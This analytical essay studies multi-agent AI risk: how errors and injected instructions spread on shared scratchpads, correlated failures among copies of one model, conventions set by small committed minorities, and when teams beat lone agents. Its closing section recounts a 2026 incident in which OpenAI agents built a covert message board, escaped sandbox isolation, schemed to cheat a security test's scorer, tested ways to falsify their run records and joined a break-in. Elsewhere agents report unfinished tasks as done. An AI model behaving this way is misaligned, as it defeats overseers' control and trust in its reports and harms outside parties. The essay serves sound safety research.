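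Obedience is also hard to measure precisely enough to rule out an outbreak. If the same text failed in 150 independent trials in a row, that would only rule out success rates above about 2%. In the example above, a 2% rate is enough for an outbreak after five hours. Laboratory tests can show that a model is much safer than its predecessors without showing that *R* would stay below 1 on a scratchpad with many thousands of reads.

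### Errors that spread without an attacker

The same formula applies to an honest mistake, with *p* as the chance that a reader believes it. Suppose an agent writes in a shared file that a certain security check is unnecessary. Because the note doesn't look like an attack, perhaps 30% of readers believe it, and 2% of those repeat it in their own notes. With 20 reads an hour, *R* reaches 1 after a little over eight hours. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a rarely repeated error can spread just as easily as a malicious instruction if agents find it more believable. The warning to look for requests to pass something on worked well against mind viruses, but it probably wouldn't help here because the note contains no such request.

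There is less evidence about errors than about attacks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents with lasting memory, email accounts and a shared chat server, and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them for two weeks. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The eleven case studies include unsafe practices passing from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when it hadn't. On a shared scratchpad, a report like that could mislead every agent that relied on it.

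The study shows that such failures can happen but was not designed to measure how often. Many of the researchers were trying to break the agents, and the setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let several people use one agent. The agents also mostly waited for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Such passive agents would read and repost less, which would keep *R* down.

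Influence can also spread through messages that appear unrelated to it. In *Thought Virus*, researchers used unrelated text to bias one agent towards a particular concept, then let it communicate with others in a network of six. The bias weakened as it passed from agent to agent but did not disappear. The researchers planted this bias deliberately, but an accidental one might spread the same way. A filter that looks for harmful instructions would find none in such messages.

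Ideas that do no obvious harm may also spread more easily than harmful ones. One cause that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, whale welfare, spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which had resisted the message about AI supremacy. The agents put aside their coding and began to design software for translating whale song.

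## What changes when thousands of agents run on the same few models?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never read each other's output. They have identical weights, so given the same text, they assign the same probabilities to every possible next word, and their answers differ only because the next word is picked at random according to those probabilities. If training left the model with a false belief or a blind spot, every copy has it. That may be partly why GPT-5's repeated attempts at the same METR task so often all succeeded or all failed.

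### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and let *r* now stand for the correlation between any two agents' failures. It is 0 if one agent's failure tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures is *np* whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures the spread around that average, is

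*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The part before the bracket is the variance if the agents fail independently. The bracket accounts for correlation between pairs of agents. Each agent has *n* − 1 others to fail alongside, so in a large group even a small correlation greatly increases the variance.

If 1,000 agents each fail 1% of the time, ten fail on average, but the standard deviation depends heavily on *r*.

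| Correlation *r* | Average failures | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.68 | 10 | 82 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 1 |

The last column, *n* divided by the bracket, gives the size of a group of independent agents whose overall failure rate would vary as much. This number can never exceed 1/*r* when agents are correlated, so at *r* = 0.1 a million agents average out their errors no better than ten independent ones would.

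The formula gives the spread but not the chance of a disaster. With *r* = 0.1, about one day in eleven could bring 109 failures and the other days none. Or nine agents could fail on a typical day, and all 1,000 on about one day in a thousand. Both patterns have an average of ten failures a day and a standard deviation of 32. If the agents were independent, the chance of even 30 failures in a day would be less than one in a million. A developer who tracks only the average would see no difference between these cases, but an organisation that can repair ten broken systems a day may be unable to repair a thousand.

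*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured *r*, the correlation between agents' errors, on sets of 50 forecasting questions. It was 0.68 for agents running the same model, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone (70.2%). Part of this correlation probably comes from questions that are hard for everyone. These agents were also wrong about a third of the time, and rarer failures, such as deleting an owner's files, could have a very different correlation.

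### Why shared notes make it worse

Agents with the same blind spot still fail at different times if they encounter the trigger separately. Suppose a model wrongly trusts a certain software package, and each of 1,000 agents running on it has a 1% chance per day of finding the package. About ten install it on a typical day, and their failures are almost independent. Now suppose the agents never look for packages themselves, but each day there is a 1% chance that a note they all read recommends this one. The average is still ten installations a day, but all 1,000 agents install the package on the same day, about one day in a hundred. On a real scratchpad the average would probably rise too, because any agent that found the package could recommend it to the rest.

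Shared notes also weaken the checks agents might make on each other. Suppose an agent posts a false claim, and three others check it. Each checker misses 10% of false claims. If they miss claims independently, all three miss one in a thousand. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot all three share, all three miss about one in twenty.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways agents can come to agree on something false. They may reach the same wrong answer separately because they share a model or a prompt, or they may conform to what other agents appear to think. Only conformity requires contact between agents. On a shared scratchpad, however, a shared model makes conformity worse, because several copies can post the same mistake separately and later readers may take this for independent confirmation.

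Separately written programs shared failures long before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately to write software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

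### Do different models make different mistakes?

Running different agents on different models helps, but less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company were more likely to agree on a wrong answer, and so were pairs of accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

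They also simulated a job market in which firms ranked applicants with randomly chosen models and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and unrelated rankings, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, around 20% got none. Some of those rejections reflect reasonable agreement about who was qualified, but applicants still got little protection from having 20 firms decide separately.

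*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reached a similar conclusion about accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that removes this effect:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In one study, researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This similarity also affects supervision, because models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model more accurate than a Llama model that did better.

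These two results are not fully independent, since both teams used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Random guessing is also a low baseline for agreement, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. If some official answers are wrong, accurate models will seem to make the same errors on those questions. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the trend, but that doesn't rule out mistakes in the answer key.

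Later work supports this in other settings. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is. In the forecasting experiment, the correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.40 when the agents ran on different models, which made ten agents worth 2.2 independent forecasters instead of 1.4. But at a correlation of 0.40, no number of agents could be worth more than about 2.5 independent forecasters.

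### How groups settle on a convention

In the examples so far, agents agreed because they think alike, but agents can also come to agree by reacting to each other. A convention is an arbitrary choice that people make because others make it, such as which side of the road to drive on. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether language models form conventions.

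The experiments used the naming game. In the main version, the software repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five rounds and was told to maximise its own points, but its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group. Groups running on each of the four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, still settled on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200 agents.

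Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents started with no preference. When the only choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose each about half the time. The bias appeared after two failed rounds. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time. These two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. By the third round agents favoured M overall, so other agents encountered M more often, which strengthened the preference.

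Running live models is too slow for simulating very large groups. So Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely each model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then simulated agents that followed these probabilities. A group could reverse its members' initial preference. For example, individual Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of the time in the smallest groups shown and every time in the largest. A developer who tested only small groups might therefore see near-random outcomes and miss a bias that would decide the outcome in every large deployment.

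There is less evidence on newer models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents, including some running GPT-5 mini, and found that the majority's influence on each agent stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, 2024) had found that this influence weakened in larger groups until coordination broke down, but that more capable models could sustain coordination in much larger groups. Better models may explain the difference, though the two studies also gave agents different choices.

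### How many agents can overturn a convention?

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used a different letter. They measured the critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that made everyone else switch. It ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, compared with about 25% in experiments with people. A convention the model already favoured was much harder to overturn, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

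The critical mass also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that could each interact only with certain others. On the network with the most unequal distribution of connections, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest. The closest thing to a well-connected agent on a shared scratchpad is probably an entry that every agent loads when it starts, and someone who controls that entry may not need any other accounts.

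An attacker might also change the agents' convention indirectly. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports one pair of conventions where a 3% minority could force a switch in one direction, but reversing it took more than 63% of agents. When a direct switch was too hard, a committed group could sometimes move everyone to a third convention first and then to its target. However, fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate convention reduced the total number of committed agents needed.

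In groups that mix models, the more capable models may have more influence. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran naming games with models from seven families, and the stronger model's choice prevailed. A few agents running a strong model might therefore set conventions for many running weaker ones, without anyone intending it.

### Do these results apply outside the games?

The most thorough attempt to replicate the naming game supports some of these findings and complicates others. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve downloadable models in groups of 24, and ten of them formed conventions. He then tested committed minorities on nine of those ten. No model switched conventions when the minority was 10% of the group, the smallest share he tried. Two switched at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, and two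 never did. The 2% result therefore looks unusual.

He also found that agents often agreed without much negotiation. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, and copies of one model tend to pick the same names. When he gave each agent its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models still always reached agreement, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth became slow and unreliable. So some of the apparent mutual influence is the correlation described above, but some is real. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so this problem doesn't affect their results.

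Barrie and Törnberg object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models may just be repeating what they learned from research papers. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was best. Flint Ashery and colleagues maintain in *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”* (2025) that real group effects can still occur. They have a point, because knowing the game doesn't explain why agents would settle on M rather than Q. For safety, it matters little where agents learned to follow the crowd, unless they do so only in games they recognise.

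A more serious objection is that these are small games in which agents have to respond to each other, earn points only by matching, and remember only earlier rounds. On Moltbook, where agents could ignore each other without penalty, they mostly did. The options in the games are also equally good, so a committed minority never has to overcome evidence that it is wrong. I would not use figures like 3% or 16% to estimate how many accounts could take over a real network.

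The objection is weaker for agents that have to coordinate their work. Coding agents on one project need to use the same file names and formats, and agents that want to exchange messages need to look in the same place. These agents gain by matching, so they might well settle on conventions as quickly as the agents in the game. The objection doesn't apply to shared errors, which agents can make without interacting.

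### What would tests of one agent have predicted?

Testing one agent thoroughly shows how many failures to expect, on average, among 1,000 copies. Giving many copies the same questions shows how often they fail on the same ones. But neither test shows how often agents in use will encounter the same trigger for failure at the same time, because that depends on what they read.

Testing an agent with no history would have failed for conventions, because the agent showed no preference between Q and M. Testing it with every possible history works, as the simulations based on recorded probabilities show. This is feasible because the game is small. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 histories.

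Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that an agent's decision to share a political post depended on both the number and the percentage of its contacts who had shared it. The agents ran on a small Mistral model and saw how many of the accounts they followed had shared each post. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but if 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. A test that measures only the percentage can easily miss this difference, and predictions based on the percentage alone were badly wrong about how far posts would spread. Once the researchers measured the response to both the number and the percentage, they could closely predict the spread among 1,000 agents, including when it would suddenly take off.

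That took about 200 queries for each combination of numbers, or roughly two million per post, for agents that had no memory and made only a yes-or-no choice. The result shows that a sudden change in a group can be predictable. But an agent on an open scratchpad may read thousands of words by strangers before it acts, and no tester could try every combination of words.

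## When can agents that share notes do what isolated agents cannot?

A shared scratchpad spreads working solutions as well as mistakes. Sharing solutions helps a group most on tasks that need several discoveries, like the break-in in the earlier example.

Suppose an agent has to complete five steps in order, with one try at each and a 5% chance of success per try. One agent finishes with probability 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3.2 million. If fifty agents try in isolation, the chance that at least one finishes is about 0.0016%. Two or three of them will probably get past the first step, but each then has to attempt the second step alone.

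If agents instead post every success and all fifty start the next step from there, the chance that at least one succeeds at a given step is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, so the group finishes all five steps about 67% of the time. The agents with a board make more tries in total, since most isolated agents stop at the first step, but their advantage comes from sharing successes. Even if each isolated agent could use five tries however it liked, it would still need all five to succeed.

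### Could one patient agent do the same?

By the same calculation, one agent that gets fifty tries at each step also has a 67% chance of finishing. If it can carry unused tries over to later steps, the same 250 tries give it a chance of more than 99%. The board may therefore only make the group faster, without giving it an ability that one agent lacks. If each try takes an hour, the fifty agents need five hours, while an agent working alone takes about a hundred hours on average. That difference matters to anyone trying to stop an attack in progress.

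This reply fails if a failed attempt ends the agent's run, for example because the agent locks itself out of a system. A lone agent then has a 1 in 3.2 million chance, however patient it is. Fifty agents with a board can go one after another, each starting from the latest posted success, and they have about a 13% chance of getting the five successes they need before their fiftieth failure. That is well below 67%, because every failure now uses up an agent, but more than 8,000 times the chance for fifty isolated agents. This approach also requires agents to make attempts that will probably end their own runs, as some of OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

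The reply also fails if the agent's budget runs out first. In the next table, each agent has a fixed number of tries and can use them on whichever step it has reached.

| Tries per agent | One agent finishes | At least one of 50 isolated agents finishes | 50 agents that share finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.0016% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.006% | 0.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 12% | Over 99.9% |
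| 50 | 10% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

Sharing notes makes a very large difference when each agent can make only five or ten tries, and almost none when each can make fifty. A shared scratchpad therefore matters most for tasks well beyond what one agent can do within its limits.

Finally, a group can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone when each member has facts the others need. An isolated agent can't get those facts by trying more times. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents made choices such as whom to hire. The facts that all four had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups running on other Claude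 models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

### An experiment with teams of five

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that shared a folder with the same number of isolated agents. The agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple grid games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has between six and ten levels, with a limit on actions per level. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same task, with no assigned roles. The agents with a shared folder used it to post their findings, failures and scores.

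Teams of five solved 8.0% of games on average. The best of five isolated agents solved 2.2%, and matching the teams would have taken 33 isolated agents. The whole gain came from four of the 25 games. The most striking was LP85, which teams of five solved in 65% of their trials and no isolated agent solved in 64 trials. A single agent's true success rate on LP85 could still be as high as about 4.6%, but even at that rate, five isolated agents would succeed only about 21% of the time.

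Park and colleagues also tested a single agent on LP85 and SB26, two games chosen because sharing had helped in them. They gave it five times the usual number of actions, the same total as a team of five. It never solved SB26, which teams solved in 15% of trials, and its success rate on LP85 peaked at 10%. This is good evidence that a board can do more than save time, but two games chosen this way can't show how often it does.

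A single agent that makes many attempts may do badly because its later attempts are not as good as its first. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that a single agent stopped improving as its history built up. Discarding the history and restarting from the best solution so far restored progress. Isolated groups and communicating teams also got stuck this way, so a shared scratchpad doesn't remove the problem, and a long one may make it worse.

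The other tasks show how agents built on each other's work. In one, they wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues ran 20 teams of three and 60 single agents for three hours each, so both groups had the same number of agent-hours. The best team scored 0.945 out of 1, compared with 0.883 for the best single agent and 0.894 for the best published result. In the winning team, one agent suggested placing pieces where they would touch as many others as possible, but its version was slow and hardly improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the message alone and made it work. A third extended it to count contact with the walls of the box.

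### What the calculation leaves out

The 67% figure assumes that notes are true, that one agent's result works for another, that reading notes takes little effort, and that agents don't repeat each other's work. It is quite sensitive to all of these assumptions. Suppose agents can't check posted successes, and one in five of the posts they build on is false. All five steps then rely on true posts only about a third of the time, and the group's chance of success falls from 67% to 22%.

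Agents differ widely in how well they handle false reports. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes gave false information. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the unreliable source, but nobody had warned it that there might be one. As false reports became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% correct, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed group runs and found that many errors emerged only after agents had seen each other's answers. Because the study covered only failures, it can't show how often seeing other answers saved a group from failing.

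There is some evidence that results transfer. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, stored records of agents' completed runs and let other agents look them up. The agents with access to these records did better on simulated household tasks and web tasks, and needed fewer steps. But a good note was not always enough in *OpenKAGE* (2026), where small groups of agents played what appears to be Minecraft. Six of 30 agents obtained obsidian, a material that takes long preparation, compared with two of 30 without sharing, though numbers this small could easily differ by chance. When agents shared raw records instead of condensed lessons, none obtained it. Two of those agents had complete instructions for the key procedure and followed them for days without success.

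Reading and repeated work both reduce the number of useful tries. If reading takes up half of the agents' tries, or if fifty agents make only 25 different attempts at each step, the group's chance falls from 67% to about 20%. Copies of one model are especially likely to repeat each other. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same software project at once, 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) with the same name. In a different test, more than half of a group chose one of two kinds of project, even though the agents could talk to each other. Park and colleagues told each agent to claim a distinct approach to prevent such repetition, so their results may be better than an unorganised board would produce.

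### Why teams often do worse

In the largest controlled comparison, teams of agents did no better on average than single agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six sets of tasks. In the structure most like a shared scratchpad, agents debated directly with each other. In another, agents worked in isolation and software joined their answers together. The table compares both structures with a single agent on five of the six sets.

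| Task | Single agent's success | Isolated group, relative to one agent | Debating group, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −5% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −70% | −42% |

Teams of agents did well at financial analysis because their members could study news, company filings and operations separately and then combine the results. They did badly at the crafting game because there was no useful way to divide the work. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. One type of team assigned the recipe and the inventory check to separate agents, although neither job needed its own agent, and used much of its budget on messages.

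The debating groups beat the isolated groups in every row. This seems to favour communication, but the isolated groups were handicapped because the software that combined their answers didn't try to choose the best one. Park and colleagues, by contrast, counted an isolated group as successful if any member succeeded.

The study is also widely known for finding that isolated groups amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that errors cause during a run, not the increase in wrong answers. Isolated groups failed 63% of the time, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents.

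Coordination also took more work as teams grew. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested up to nine agents and estimated that doubling a team roughly tripled its total turns. On web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. We can't infer much from these results about thousands of agents on a board, where no agent has to answer every message.

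*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and also found that gains over single agents were often minimal. It identified 14 kinds of failure. According to the review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of the failures in one breakdown came from poor specification, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from agents working at cross purposes or not passing on information, and the rest came from poor checking. Poor specification is largely a design problem, so better-designed teams might avoid many of those failures. Still, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* says most developers don't need a multi-agent system.

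### Collaboration on Moltbook

Moltbook seems to offer a test of collaboration without a designer. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched 60,045 technical threads from the site's first three weeks. They found only 164 that met their criteria for collaboration: at least three agents, at least five comments, a duration of at least half an hour, and a technical keyword.

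Each thread received a score from 0 to 1. A thread earned 0.3 for containing code, 0.2 for including tests and 0.2 for valid Python syntax. The remaining 0.3 depended on the length and emotional tone of the comments. Only 11 of the 164 threads, or 6.7%, reached the 0.5 that counted as success. Collaborative threads also scored an average of 0.88 standard deviations lower than single-agent threads of similar length in the same communities. If scores followed a bell curve, the average single-agent thread would score higher than about 81% of the collaborative ones.

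This is weak evidence that collaboration made the agents' work worse. The score doesn't measure whether anyone solved the problem, and a thread that solved one in plain words could score at most 0.3. An agent that posts several times in its own thread may just be publishing code, while a discussion among several agents may never have been meant to produce any. Yee and Koh also warn that the collaborative threads may have involved harder problems. The data does show that sustained technical discussion was rare, which fits the other evidence that Moltbook's agents mostly ignored each other.

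### Larger teams in 2026

Anthropic had more success with 45 agents that shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, then a separate agent decided whether each one was new and valid. The agents sharing the forum found 266 flaws when running on Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 21 for isolated agents running on the same model.

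This comparison doesn't pass the isolation test, because the group used about 27 million tokens and the isolated agents used 6.5 million. The isolated agents also had to search particular parts of the code, while the group could look anywhere and found about half of its flaws outside those parts. In the parts that both searched, they found about the same number of flaws per token, but only 12 flaws were found by both. The agents in the group had built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, so sharing may have changed which flaws they found more than how many they found per token.

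The same company got poor results when the parts of a task depended on each other. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, and every game was bad, whether the agents formed their own teams, had prescribed roles or took orders from a chief executive. Groups running on the older Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. In groups running on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview, agents avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and got most of their changes accepted. Better models may therefore make coordination easier, although they did not make the games better.

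Agents can succeed at interdependent work when automatic tests show whether a change is an improvement. Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* describes an Anthropic project in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They produced roughly 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 sessions over about two weeks. The agents kept their progress in shared code and test results, so later sessions could continue from earlier ones. These are Anthropic's own claims, and there was no comparison with isolated agents.

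### Which features of a task decide the outcome?

The most important feature of a task is probably whether agents can check their own progress. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 can tell when it has cleared a level, and an agent packing pieces gets a score, so false or useless posts do limited damage. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of command-line tasks where the feedback may not show which partial solution is better. Park and colleagues found that teams of two did no better on it than two isolated agents.

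The task must also be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The exact threshold is uncertain because it comes from only six sets of tasks, but the general idea makes sense. Five isolated agents that each succeed 45% of the time already have a 95% chance of at least one success. If the task is so hard that no agent ever makes the first discovery, a board is useless.

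Each agent also needs a large enough budget to explore. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the two main studies. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave a team the same total budget as one agent, so every added agent left less for the others. Park and colleagues normally gave each team member a full budget. When they instead divided one agent's budget among five, the team did worse than the single agent on both games they tested. Adding agents to a board is therefore most useful to someone with the resources to give each one a large enough budget.

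Sharing notes can help even when steps have to come in a fixed order. The five-step example and the crafting game both have such steps, but in the game a single agent can usually do each one easily, so it gains little from other agents' discoveries. Tasks that split into nearly separate parts also suit teams. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes the share of tasks that split this way as an open problem, but predicts that most economically relevant tasks do.

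Breaking into a computer system has many of the features that favour sharing. It can require several rare discoveries, an agent can often tell whether an attempt worked, and a method that works for one agent may work for others with the same tools. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents became more capable by using exploits that other agents had shared on their message board.

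## What happened when OpenAI's agents built their own message board?

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found ways to leave each other messages. By July they were using these messages to work out how to cheat on a security test, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on the agents' messages and the records of their runs. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

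### The first board

The messages passed through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran a copy inside its research systems so that agents could install software without going online. Each agent had its own sandbox, but the sandboxes shared that copy of Artifactory.

On 8 May, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive. The task was impossible because the agent had no internet access, though OpenAI hadn't intended this. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there in the process. On 12 May, a second agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking whoever found the file to upload it.

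By the next day, other agents looking around Artifactory were finding notes like this and leaving their own. They didn't need to break in, because OpenAI had given them all a login for installing software. OpenAI later found that, in rare cases, agents had learned during training to use improvised channels like this. An agent would first write to a shared system, often to store notes for itself or to test something, and other agents sometimes took this text as a sign that they weren't alone. The board began without anyone planning it, much as Grassé's termites begin a nest. But once the agents had noticed each other, they started exchanging messages on purpose.

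By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly thanks to information on the board. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 11 June OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model, which could read the messages earlier models had left. This model was apparently the unreleased one that later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

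### An alert and an outage

On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning of its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call still advised that the run didn't need to stop, and it continued.

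Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. OpenAI's responders found that somebody had taken control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. On 6 July they brought a fresh copy online, without the old messages. Staff had identified the message board more than a week earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about it or see why communication between agents mattered.

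OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied from this group started at about 21:00 UTC. By 17:00 the next day, some were exchanging messages through Artifactory again, using a different method. The old board's contents had been erased, but most of the agents using the new board ran on a model that had trained while the old board existed.

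### The board of 8 July

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About seven hours after finding that it could create folders in Artifactory, it concluded that its task was impossible. It had also noticed other agents using the same system, so at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. OpenAI's chronology puts the first message at 16:01, which is consistent with this account if that entry was one of the agent's early test folders.

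Other agents quickly found the request and worked out how to reply. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 had inspired them, but in its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts), it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

ExploitGym tests whether an agent can break into a program. Each task specifies a security flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In many of the tasks, the flaw can't be used to break in. The agents that looked for help usually had one of these tasks.

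Within an hour of the first message, an agent posted an idea for calculating the flags without breaking into anything. Another agent later confirmed the method by checking it against a flag it had captured. This was a general way to cheat, and it would have worked, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read the record of their run and fail them if they had not obtained the flag by breaking in. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to find the flag in its record.

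So the agents spent the next few days looking for a way to make a calculated flag look honestly earned. Some tried to replace the programs they had to break into with easier versions, and others tried to interfere with the scoring. They also developed ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain small tests of these methods. By 13 July, the agents had not found the general cheat they were looking for.

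The false belief about the scorer may have spread on the board, where agents passed it on as fact. But isolated agents could have made the same mistake, since they were mostly copies of one model and could read the same paper. The belief was also hard to test, because an agent could find out how the scorer behaved only by submitting an answer, which ended its run.

### How the group organised itself

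About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They left more than a million entries, most of them fragments of files, because a folder name can hold only a short text. After piecing the fragments together, Wijk and colleagues counted over 70,000 messages and files.

About 53% of the classifiable messages shared information or ideas, and 27% were questions or requests. About a third were replies that named a particular sender or recipient, though this strict count probably misses many replies. On Moltbook, by contrast, few comments received a reply. These agents most likely replied more because they needed each other's help. They were all trying to pass the same test, and a trick that worked for one could work for hundreds.

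#### Shared conventions

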